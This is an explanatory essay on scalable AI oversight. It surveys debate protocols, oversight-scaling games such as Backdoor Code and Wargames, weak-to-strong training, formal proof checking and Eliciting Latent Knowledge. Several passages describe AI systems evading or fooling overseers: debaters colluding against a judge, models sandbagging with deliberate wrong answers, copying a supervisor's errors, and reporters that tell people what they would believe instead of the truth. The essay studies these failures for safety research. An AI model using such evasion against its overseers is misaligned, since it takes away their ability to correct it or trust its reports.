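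If a challenger has to guess which half of a 1,000-step argument to dispute at each stage, it will reach the argument's single flaw in only about one debate in 1,000. It can tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks will be correct. A patient would face this problem if her second surgeon felt sure, from long experience, that the statistical case for an operation was wrong but could not say where.

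### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol that avoids obfuscation by making the defender write out its complete argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger names a faulty step, and the judge examines only that one. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

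Obfuscation fails here because the challenger can check every step with about as much work as the defender needed to write them. The dishonest defender of the 600-digit number would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor and could never finish.

People do not always agree about a step, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain judgements. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study as badly flawed and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If the challenger disputes this estimate, the researchers ask a sample of people and compare the result with the estimate.

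This version works only if small errors in such estimates make little difference to the final answer. The number of judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it is large. If an error in the estimates changes the probability of the final answer by no more than the size of the error, settling one disputed step with the constants in the published protocol would take roughly 20 million judgements. The theorem is about how the number of judgements scales, and a practical version would need a much smaller sample.

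A more basic limitation is that doubly-efficient debate offers a guarantee only when a complete argument exists and is short enough to write down. A system may reach a correct conclusion from patterns in a vast amount of data, or by reasoning that would be astronomically long if every step were spelled out in human terms, and the guarantee does not cover these cases.

### Estimating instead of accusing

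*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, allows much longer arguments because the debaters never write them out in full. It also relieves the challenger of having to find the flaw:

1. The defender, here called the *prover*, splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The challenger, called the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
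4. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it earns more the larger the error was.

The prover also receives a reward at the start if the initial estimate favours its answer, and further rewards when it correctly predicts how later estimates will conflict with earlier ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a false argument has 1,000 subclaims in a single round, that one of them is wrong, and that neither side can find it. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false but that each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points and the prover earns almost nothing. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that it cannot find itself.

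Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can give the same answers when all 1,000 subclaims are true. The honest prover then cannot find an estimate that is out by more than 0.1 points either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

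A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If we choose 50 of the 200 at random and treat them as wrong, each has a 25% chance of being chosen, and the conclusion is certain to change. So ρ = 1/0.25 = 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000.

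Completeness depends on stability, but soundness does not. Without stability, the honest prover may fail to establish a true claim, but a dishonest prover still cannot expect to gain from a false one. This failure is safer than one that rewards false claims.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may still fail on a particular one. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round and reaches about a billion with ten subclaims. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and fixed.

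### A limit on debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender lists its subclaims and says which are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. Otherwise, it picks one subclaim at random for further debate, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The challenger does not need to know which subclaims are false.

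If the conclusion is false, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. The table shows how much this depends on the type of argument.

| What the conclusion needs | Fewest errors that would overturn it | ρ | Chance of picking a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps of an argument | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A majority, with 151 of 300 studies in favour | 1 | 151 | 0.7% |
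| A majority, with 200 of 300 studies in favour | 50 | 4 | 25% |

When each subclaim rests on further subclaims, the chances of exposing an error at each level multiply together. With three levels, 300 subclaims under each claim, and ρ = 4 throughout, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64. About 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would require judging 27 million claims. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

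Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if the challenger and the judge can learn about the subclaims only by asking for human judgements on them one at a time. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, the challenger and judge would have to examine at least a third of them to be right two times out of three. Repeated halving can finish in ten exchanges only if the challenger already knows where the flaw is or can work it out. Doing better would require knowing something about how people judge, beyond the answers they give.

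A similar condition applies when there is no opponent. To avoid relying on two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses protocols with a single prover. They are designed for conclusions that would still hold if people answered a small share of the questions wrongly. If a conclusion would survive 10% wrong answers, it can be false only if more than 10% are wrong. Checking 20 answers at random would then have about an 88% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 2% if there were a single flaw in 1,000 steps. The protocols also have to verify that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

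These results help most with claims that have plenty of spare evidence, such as a medical recommendation supported by many independent trials. They help much less with the claim that a program has no security holes, because a single hole makes it false. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and using the majority answer, but this does not help against mistakes that most of those people share. For exact mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs instead.

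### When the verifier makes mistakes

The proofs about debate treat a person's judgement of a single step as correct by definition. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a debate can reach the wrong answer even when the debaters follow every rule. Experiments by Carro and colleagues showed that real judges are far from the ideal judge these proofs assume.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, analyses a person who questions a single model and may carry out her checks wrongly. Two error rates describe each round:

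- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly.
- 1 − *c* is the highest probability that she carries out the check wrongly, so *c* is the lowest probability that she does it correctly.

A false claim is sure to fail a round only if she does the check correctly and the check exposes the error. The probability that it passes is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q)

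She rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. If the rates are the same in all *n* rounds, she accepts a false claim with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ. She accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ, where *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate response. More checks protect her against false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim.

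In the paper's numerical example, a person checks whether one table of numbers is the product of two others. She could multiply the two tables again, or use a shortcut that multiplies all three by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes the shortcut at most half the time, so q = 0.5. Suppose she carries out each shortcut check correctly 99.15% of the time and the model responds adequately 99% of the time. For the same total effort, she could do the full multiplication once, with a 93.8% chance of getting it right.

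| Method | Accepts a false claim (at most) | Accepts a true claim (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Five shortcuts | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Only the five shortcuts are guaranteed to meet a target of accepting at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Ten shortcuts done equally well would lower the share of false claims accepted to 0.1%, but they would also lower the share of true claims accepted to 83%.

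Her reliability in this example is assumed rather than measured. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too. The analysis also requires *q* and *c* to stay the same whatever the model writes. That is reasonable when she checks a column of arithmetic that she picks at random herself. It is much harder to justify when she judges whether a medical study is sound, because a persuasive system may make her more likely to err.

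Repeating a weak check gains little, even for a person who never makes a mistake. Suppose a conference timetable has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one of them. If she keeps drawing requirements at random, each check misses the broken one with probability q = 0.999, and she needs about 3,000 checks to bring the risk of accepting the timetable below 5%. Going through the whole list once takes at most 1,000 checks and is certain to find the fault.

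### Correctness and understanding

All these guarantees concern whether the overseer reaches the correct verdict, not whether she understands the reasons for it. The colour-blind woman becomes certain that the balls differ in colour, but she still can't see the difference. The judge in the debate about primes learns that 899 is not prime and that the defender's argument therefore fails, but not how many primes there are below 1,000.

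These proofs deal with understanding only by assuming that a person can judge the final step. Doubly-efficient debate makes the strongest assumption, that a person can check any step of the argument, although she reads only the one in dispute.

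## How does oversight change as the gap grows?

Neither the proofs nor most of the experiments show how quickly oversight gets worse as systems improve. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this by having models of different ability play four oversight games against each other. They then calculated whether a chain of overseers, each a little weaker than the system it checks, could oversee a more capable system than a single overseer could.

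### Two ratings for every model

In each game, a model gets one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to get past an overseer. The Elo formula turns the difference between two such ratings into a chance of winning. Engels and colleagues then relate each rating to the model's general ability, *g*, by a line with three parts:

- rating = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- rating = E₁ + m × (g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
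- rating = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, the model is too weak to play sensibly, and a small improvement makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds *m* points to the rating. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so extra ability doesn't help. For example, two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, even if one is cleverer than the other.

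All three parts appeared in a simple test game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Weak models wrote programs that played badly, and better models wrote better ones. Once a model had found the winning method, extra ability did not improve its results.

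The slope *m* can differ between the two roles, so oversight can get harder even when the gap in general ability stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer and a system have equal general ability, but the overseer starts 300 rating points ahead and so wins 85% of the time. The overseer's slope is 1 and the system's is 2. After both gain 300 points of general ability, the overseer's lead is gone. After another 300 points, the overseer wins only 15% of the time, although the two are still equal in general ability.

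The upper plateau is a reason for hope, because if a system's skill at evading oversight stops growing once its general ability reaches some level, further gains in ability don't make it harder to oversee. But the overseer's skill can level off too, and making the overseer more able beyond that point doesn't improve oversight.

### Results from the four games

In Debate, the judge is the overseer. Mafia is a party game of hidden roles, Backdoor Code is a code review test, and Wargames is a role-play exercise in containing an AI. The last column of the table gives the predicted chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

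| Game | Overseers' ratings as ability rises | Systems' ratings as ability rises | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rise | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rise faster | Rise | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rise slowly | Rise faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rise | Almost flat | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from the fitted lines without running the chains of overseers, using the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. They predict even lower rates against stronger systems, and report that success drops quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

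Debate is an exception only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Its success rate levels off at about 50%, so a judge who is right 51.7% of the time is barely better than chance. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so the four percentages don't show that debate is five times as good a protocol as Wargames.

The slopes alone do not determine the outcome either. Wargames had the lowest predicted success, even though its overseers improved with ability and its systems hardly did, which is the pattern a developer would want. The first overseer in the chain is the weakest, and giving it a less able system to check helps little if a system's rating hardly depends on that system's ability.

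Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Overseers start well ahead, and even the strongest systems won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers. But the systems' ratings climb faster, so the overseers' lead should eventually disappear. However, stronger models won more often because more of their attempts worked. Their working attempts escaped notice no more often than those of weaker models. Once nearly every attempt works, this source of improvement will run out and the systems' ratings may level off, which makes the forecast less certain.

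### Nested oversight, step by step

*Nested oversight* replaces one large gap with several small ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The calculation is simplest when both slopes equal 1. Let *G* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. Let *A* be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the rating lead it would have over a system exactly as able as itself. With *n* equal steps,

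chance of success = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

The table applies this formula to two cases.

| Steps | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 1,200, advantage 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 83.1% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 75.5% |

The two cases are equally hard with a single step, because an 800-point advantage reduces a 1,200-point gap to 400 points. Extra steps affect them very differently.

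If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. Smaller steps don't help, because an overseer with no advantage wins only half the time even against an equally able system. Each additional step therefore roughly halves the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

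With the 800-point advantage, three steps of 400 points leave the overseer 400 points ahead at every step. It wins each step 91% of the time, and all three 75% of the time. Seven steps of about 171 points raise the chance of winning each step to 97.4%. Beyond seven, the added chances to lose outweigh the better odds at each step. The overseer wins a single step at most 99% of the time, which is its chance against a system of equal ability, so 20 steps mean 20 risks of at least 1%.

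Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches

n = G × ln(10) / 400

For a gap of 1,200 this gives 6.9. In other words, the best step is about 174 points long, whatever the total distance.

Nesting can therefore only extend an advantage that the overseer already has. In the games where the overseer's slope was steeper (Debate, Mafia and Wargames), the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps, but a single step was best again for larger ones because the overseers had lost their early lead.

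Even the favourable case in the table fails 17% of the time. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with safety standards for other dangerous technologies. The American standard for nuclear reactors, for example, is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. The overseer would need an advantage of about 2,100 points to bring the failure rate of the seven-step chain down to one in 10,000, far more than the results from any of the four games suggest.

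### How far can the calculation be trusted?

The 400-point predictions extend the fitted lines beyond the tested range, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. The forecasts for the four games also leave out the lower and upper plateaus, the most original part of the framework, and so assume that no rating levels off.

The measure of general ability is also doubtful. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the one they prefer. A model can rank higher there because its replies are more pleasant to read, even if it is no better at reviewing code. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some irregular results among the weaker models in the counting game.

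In Debate, the systems' flat line depends on the two debaters really opposing each other. If they cooperated to mislead the judge, the judge would lose the objections that made the task manageable, and the measured line doesn't cover that case. In all four games, the models deceived because the researchers told them to, so a model trained to deceive, or one with its own reasons to, might deceive more successfully.

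In the calculation, a system becomes an overseer as soon as its own overseer has won one game against it. In practice, developers would also have to establish that the system will oversee honestly, and catching it or failing to catch it in one task is limited evidence about that.

#### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the result could be too low or too high. If three steps each succeed 91% of the time, the chain succeeds 75% of the time when they are independent and 91% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. A shared cause of failure can therefore make a chain more reliable than the product of the chances, provided that 91% is the right figure for each step.

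A step in a chain of overseers is less reliable when the overseer and the system it checks share blind spots, because an overseer tends to miss mistakes it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If this trend continues, overseers near the top of the chain will be the most likely to share the errors of the systems they check.

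Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. For two models that wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

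chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why accuracy matters more than correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

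Shared errors also distort the evidence for trusting the next model in a chain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a programme in which each generation of AI agents, working with people, judges whether the next is safe to deploy. Suppose the agents produce ten studies, each with an even chance of clearing a dangerous successor by mistake. If the studies are independent, all ten will be wrong about one time in 1,000. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they may be wrong together half the time. The developers would then deploy a dangerous model while believing they had strong evidence of its safety. Debate and similar protocols do not yet offer a good way to combine uncertain evidence when the pieces depend on each other.

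### Other measurements of the curve

A single success rate can hide two opposite trends. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well language models judge solutions written by weaker and stronger models. As the models writing the solutions got stronger, the judges came to accept nearly all of the right answers but rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easier to spot than those a strong model still makes.

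Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the judge catches 80% of the 40 wrong ones, so eight wrong answers get through. A stronger model gets 90 right, but the judge catches only 30% of the ten wrong ones, so seven get through. The final results improve slightly even though the judge now misses most errors. If the stronger model started giving wrong answers on purpose, the judge would offer little protection.

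This also means a developer can't measure a judge once and rely on the result afterwards. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise found that stronger models' wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often, and recommends measuring the check's error rate again whenever the model producing the work changes.

The method of checking can change how much accuracy falls as the gap grows. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested every pairing of judge and agent among four models from the same family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on records of agents behaving deceptively. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help. Judges that used formal verification, in which software tests claims against exact rules, stayed above 90% accuracy for agents of every size, and even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent. This agrees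 with the maze experiment, where people caught errors when the check was easy and could expose a wrong answer. Formal verification helps only where someone can write down the rules that the agent should have followed.

On some tasks, the gap seems to matter little. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a second model's disagreement with an answer is a sign that the answer is wrong. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the size of the ability gap between the two models made no clear difference, and pairs of same-sized models from different families did best. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, a stronger second model helped, probably because it had learned facts that the first model lacked.

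No single curve fits all these results. How quickly oversight declines depends on the kind of error, the kind of check and what the overseer already knows, so a developer would have to measure the curve for each important use.

### Crossing the gap by training alone

In *weak-to-strong generalization*, the overseer labels examples as well as she can, and developers train the stronger system on her labels. They hope that it learns the task she had in mind without learning her mistakes. The overseer does not have to follow an explanation. Similarly, an experienced ornithologist given a beginner's labeled birdsong recordings would see that they were sorted by species, even if a fifth of the labels were wrong, and could name the birds more accurately than the beginner.

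Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method, expected it to work for the same reason. A strong model may already have the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform. Their experiments used models ranging from GPT-4 down to one whose initial training took about a ten-millionth as much computation.

The effect of a wider gap differed between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, stronger students recovered a larger share of the gap, often more than half. On chess puzzles, the share was above 40% for some small gaps but shrank as the student got stronger, and was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was only a little stronger than the supervisor. This is discouraging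 because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

For the language questions, Burns and colleagues changed the training slightly to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap was small, the change made results slightly worse.

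The added reward encourages the student to favor its own confident predictions over its supervisor's answers. This helps when those predictions are attempts at the truth and are more accurate than the supervisor's. It would be dangerous if the system had learned some other goal, because training would then strengthen the answers that the supervisor was trying to correct.

#### Why the results may be too optimistic

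Future systems may be much better at imitating their supervisors than the strong models in these experiments were. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may learn to predict exactly which mistakes a human labeller will make, and could score perfectly in training by repeating them. The strong models had no such practice at imitating weak models, but they still copied some of their supervisors' errors. Larger strong models copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

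The students had probably also seen similar questions with correct answers in the text they were first trained on. The knowledge that matters in a superhuman system may not appear in any human text, which could make it harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this with an image model that had learned from pictures without labels. When trained on a weaker model's labels, it still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so the method does not depend entirely on the student having seen the answers before.

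#### Later assessments

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still generally do worse than students trained on correct ones. When the new questions differ from the training questions, labels that are confidently wrong can ruin what the student learns. The paper's approach is to work out which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust, and its title describes the result as "near-lossless".

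The supervisor's accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of student, that usefulness depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student learns. Suppose one supervisor makes scattered mistakes on 20% of examples, and another is wrong about a single topic that makes up 10% of them. A student may ignore the scattered mistakes as noise but learn the consistent one as a rule, and so do better with the less accurate supervisor.

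Wen and colleagues found that one of their AI agents' best methods for small models brought no clear gain with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that asking Claude only to choose between two replies, without reasoning first, may have drawn out its knowledge poorly.

Weak-to-strong training also gives the overseer less information than an explanation would. When the model disagrees with some of her labels, she has to decide whether it has corrected her mistakes or learned the wrong task. In the experiments, the researchers could check this against the correct answers.

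### Small steps in practice

Burns and colleagues also tested a version of nesting. They used the weakest model's labels to train a slightly larger model, used that model's labels to train a larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes up to the strongest model. Compared with training the strongest model directly on the weakest model's labels, this clearly improved results on chess puzzles, especially for the strongest students. It helped only a little on language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

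The difference seems to lie in how each task responds to the gap. Small steps help when the size of the gap causes the loss, as in chess. On the preference task, even a small step recovered little, so a chain of them had little gain to add to. Similarly, in the nested games, many short steps are worth taking only if each one is nearly certain to succeed.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a single step up in ability in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could write training examples but could not change the training method. An automated audit tested the results for ten known failures, including deception and flattery.

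In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This is encouraging because a weaker model achieved most of what a much larger human-led effort had achieved.

But Sonnet was only slightly less capable than Opus. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Sonnet also did not have to judge whether Opus was behaving well, because it could aim for a better score on the audit. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach cannot address failures that nobody can yet measure. They also expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days at a time. Each attempted fix would then take far longer to test, and alignment could fall behind as models became more capable.

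## What is left when the overseer cannot follow the explanation?

Sonnet could improve a stronger model that it did not understand because an automated audit scored every attempt. A person who cannot follow a system's explanation also needs another way to check that the system is right. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, and anyone can check a forecast of next year's share prices by waiting a year. But some important questions allow neither test. A patient who chooses surgery, for example, never learns how she would have done on drugs instead.

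### When a program can check the answer

Lean is a computer language for writing proofs. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that it does. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or whether anyone has read it.

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 15 months. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was only 129 pages, but experts needed months to check it. Lean would have rejected an earlier version at a serious gap, which a reviewer found two months into checking and Wiles took a year to repair.

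The kernel checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics, but not that it is the statement people meant. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem and by mistake requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so there can be no counterexample, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Lean's conventions can also mislead. It defines 3 − 5 as 0 for whole numbers starting at zero, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean.

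People therefore still have to read the statement, which was easy for Fermat's theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the theorem's one-line statement. A program called Comparator confirmed that this statement matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The agents also wrote many definitions that nobody may ever read, but a badly chosen one could not change what the theorem means, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers.

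Other theorems need more careful reading. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do substantially better. To know what Lean has checked, a reader must look at what the formal version counts as a method and an operation. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that the formal version leaves out division, which the paper's main theorem allows. This hardly matters for the exponent, but the formal proof covers slightly less than the paper.

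Reading the statements is still far less work than reading the proofs. For one set of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem. Lean had two ways of extracting a piece of text, and they gave different results, one empty and one not. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel was sound. The false proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns Lean code into a fast program, was correct, and Lean lists this assumption when a user checks what a proof depends on. The Claude agents' proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two external checking programs accepted it.

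Proofs without a formal version are less secure. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

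### Correct but not yet understood

Mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct and still have little idea why the theorem is true. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls manuscripts like this one "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to be "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the manuscripts.

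One of these groups is studying a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers had relied on this hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems always take exponentially long to solve. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the group's three leaders include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis. Lean has already checked the proof, so the group's main task is to explain it.

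In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes receiving such a result in his own field: "Yes, there's a Lean proof. But that doesn't give me any understanding." He also complained that the paper did not put its new ideas up front. Fortune (2026) quotes a demanding definition, in which understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea.

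Mathematicians have come close to this with half of the matrix result, the faster method. OpenAI published it in early October. Maier reports that by the end of November, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof that the method works. Three other researchers had extended it to more kinds of numbers and shown that arguments of this type can't go below 9/4. Shpilka (2026) wrote an account for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The other half, the proof that no method can beat 9/4, is newer and runs to 111 pages.

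That later paper also contained a result that OpenAI had missed. While proving its main theorem, the model proved a lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians read the proof and realised that it settled a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI's formal version did not cover ordinary circuits. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the whole formal proof, ran it through two checkers, and then supplied the missing step in Lean (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

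A person who can read the formal statement and trusts the kernel therefore loses no accuracy by not following the proof. She oversees what is being proved and leaves the proof itself to the machine. An explanation would still help her in other ways, for example by giving her ideas to use elsewhere or a sense of which question to ask next. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would do many new things with them. He notes that the alternative is to leave the understanding to AI as well.

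### When events settle the question

An overseer who cannot follow a forecaster's reasoning can still count how often the forecaster is right. But an explanation is most useful before the result is known, when it might still prevent a mistake.

The value of a track record depends on how rare the errors are and how much harm each one does. If a medical system gives disastrous advice in 1% of cases, its users need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the rate is one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 cases. That many trials may be acceptable for weather forecasts, but not where one error could kill thousands of people.

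Some errors also take a long time to show. Suppose a firm uses AI to double its output of code, and the share of changes it later reverses does not rise. That would be good evidence that quickly noticed faults had not become more common. But a security hole may cause no trouble for years, and a low rate of reversals doesn't show that anyone understood the code.

A track record is also only as reliable as the instruments used to measure it. Cotra and two colleagues soon turned her worry about tampering with cameras and sensors into a research problem.

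### What the system knows and what it reports

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the owners choose the sequence whose forecast they like best. In one sequence, a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, so the forecast shows the diamond in place. But to forecast that image, the predictor may have had to work out what the thief would do. If so, it contains the information that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to get that information out.

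The owners could train a *reporter* to read the predictor's internal activity and answer their questions, using cases where they believe they know the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out, while a *human simulator* predicts and reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Owners' belief |
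|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and covered the lens with a photograph | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the owners are wrong. If the training data includes such cases, the simulator scores higher than the translator. For example, if the owners are wrong about 1% of the training cases, the simulator matches all their labels and the translator matches 99%.

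Training a system to give explanations that people accept creates the same incentive. The system may learn to give the answer people would believe instead of the one its own information supports, and testing it on questions that people can answer correctly will not reveal the difference. The translators that Kim and Lee trained to rewrite a solver's work carry a similar risk.

#### The main replies

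The owners could make themselves harder to fool by adding cameras, weighing the pedestal or asking AI assistants to investigate suspicious plans. The reporters would then differ in fewer cases. But a human simulator could learn to imitate these better-informed owners, and it would still give the wrong answer wherever they were fooled.

Training could also favor the reporter that needs less computation. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so reading off the answer might take less computation than simulating a person's beliefs about a video. Christiano and colleagues object that the predictor may represent the world very differently from people, for example as a mass of individual atoms. Finding "the diamond" in such a model might take more computation than imitating a person.

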